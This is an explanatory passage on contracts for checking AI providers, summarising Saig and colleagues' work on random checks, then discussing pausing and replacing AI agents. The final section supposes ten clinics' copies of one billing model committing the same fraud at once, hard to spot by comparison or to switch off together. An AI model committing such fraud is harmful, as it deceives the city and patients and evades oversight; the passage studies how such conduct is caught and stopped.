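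Random checks can lower the customer's costs, but they require larger and less frequent payments. The customer could check one job in ten and pay 10 each time it finds that the provider used the good model. The provider would still expect to earn 1 per job, but checking would cost the customer only 0.1 per job, so it would keep 0.9. If it checked one job in a hundred and paid 100, it would keep 0.99. This is Becker's argument for rare inspection, with rewards in place of fines. Saig and colleagues prove that such a customer can usually keep saving by checking less often and paying more, so no best contract exists. The payments soon become too large for any real customer to afford and too uncertain for a risk-averse provider to rely on.

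The customer may face either of two realistic restrictions. It may be unable to commit to how often it checks, as in the inspection game, or the contract may not allow it to pay more after a check than without one. In the example, either restriction removes the benefit of random checks, leaving the customer with nothing again. In some other cases, random checks still save money under one of these restrictions.

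Saig and colleagues calculated contracts from two existing sets of test data. The first contained answers by three OpenAI models to 805 prompts. The cheap check measured whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the thorough one asked judges whether they preferred it to a reference answer. The best contract paid $0.03 for a long answer without further checking. It sent a short answer to the judges and paid $0.47 if they preferred it. Short answers were the ones worth checking because GPT-4o Mini, a cheaper model, tended to write longer answers than the more expensive GPT-4o.

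The customer gained $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective checking. This assumes that each preferred answer is worth $2 to the customer.

The second set covered attempts by six OpenAI models to fix 500 software bugs. The customer first ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When testing was cheap, the customer ran the extra tests under the best contract if both of the first two passed. As testing became more expensive, the customer ran them only if both failed, which happens less often with a good model, and eventually not at all. When Saig and colleagues varied the number of tests, the best combination was three tests at first and seventeen later.

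No provider took part in either exercise, so the results show only what providers should do if they want to maximise profit. Finding the best contract can also be computationally intractable when there are many models and the two checks are related. It is much easier when there are only a few models, or when the checks are independent, as separate software tests roughly are.

### Stopping an AI agent without deterring it

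Closure can stop harm even when it deters nobody, and this matters more for AI agents than for clinics. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing a model built for long tasks and later restoring it under monitoring. The pause required only that OpenAI be able to take the model out of use, whether or not the model feared it.

A suspended contractor returns with more to lose, but a model paused in this way returns with the same goals unless the developer retrains it. Any improvement therefore has to come from retraining, or from tighter limits or better monitoring after it returns.

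Replacing an AI agent can be quick, because a contractor that finds a fault in one copy can withdraw them all. But if ten clinics use the same model for billing, all ten may start committing the same fraud in the same week. The city could not spot the problem by comparing clinics, since all their figures would be wrong in the same way. It would also struggle to switch off all ten copies at once unless the clinics could still book appointments and send bills without the model.
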